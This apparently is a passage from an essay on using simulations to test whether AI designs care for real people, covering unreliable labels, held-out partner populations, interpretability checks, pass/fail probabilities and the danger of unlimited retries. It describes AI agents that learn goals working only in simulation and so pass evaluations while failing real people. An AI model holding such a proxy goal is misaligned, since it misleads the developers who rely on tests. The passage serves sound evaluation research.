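The simplest improvement is to make labels unreliable during training. Some agents could have no label, some statues could carry one, and the reward could depend on whether help reached a being that needed it. An agent that followed the label would then lose reward. Including agents with different bodies, abilities and habits would similarly penalise an agent that cared only about its own kind.

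Tests can also vary the AI's partners, as Melting Pot does with held-out populations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a contest that ranked language-model agents in scenarios new to them, then had the top five play one another to decide the winner. But every participant in such a test is a program, including any simulated humans added for variety, so an AI that had learned to care about simulated agents of every kind, but not about real people, would also pass. Ruling out that possibility requires real people at some stage.

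A developer could also examine what the agent's neural network represents when it decides to help. If changing only the internal signal for the label makes the agent stop helping, the label was probably guiding its decision. This test can distinguish between goals that produce identical behaviour, but only if the developer finds the right signal. It is less useful if the agent has never encountered a human, because its network may not represent humans. A language model does represent humans, so a developer could check whether the representations that guide its treatment of simulated agents also respond to descriptions of people.

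These methods could make simulations good at rejecting designs, even if they can't certify one. Suppose 20% of proposed designs would treat people well, and 95% of these pass the simulation. Suppose 60% of the bad designs pass too, because they have learned a goal that works only there. A design that passes then has a 28% chance of being good, up from 20%, while one that fails has only a 3% chance. The pass adds little, but the failure is a good reason to reject the design. (Some failures will be misleading, as when an agent starves because the grid was too difficult.)

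Rejecting designs that fail is less useful if developers keep revising a design until it passes. Even if each bad design had only a 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 would pass, assuming their results are independent. Retries therefore need a limit, although *a way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* presents unlimited retries as an advantage. Developers could also hold out some worlds and partners for the final test, and publish how many designs they tried before one passed.
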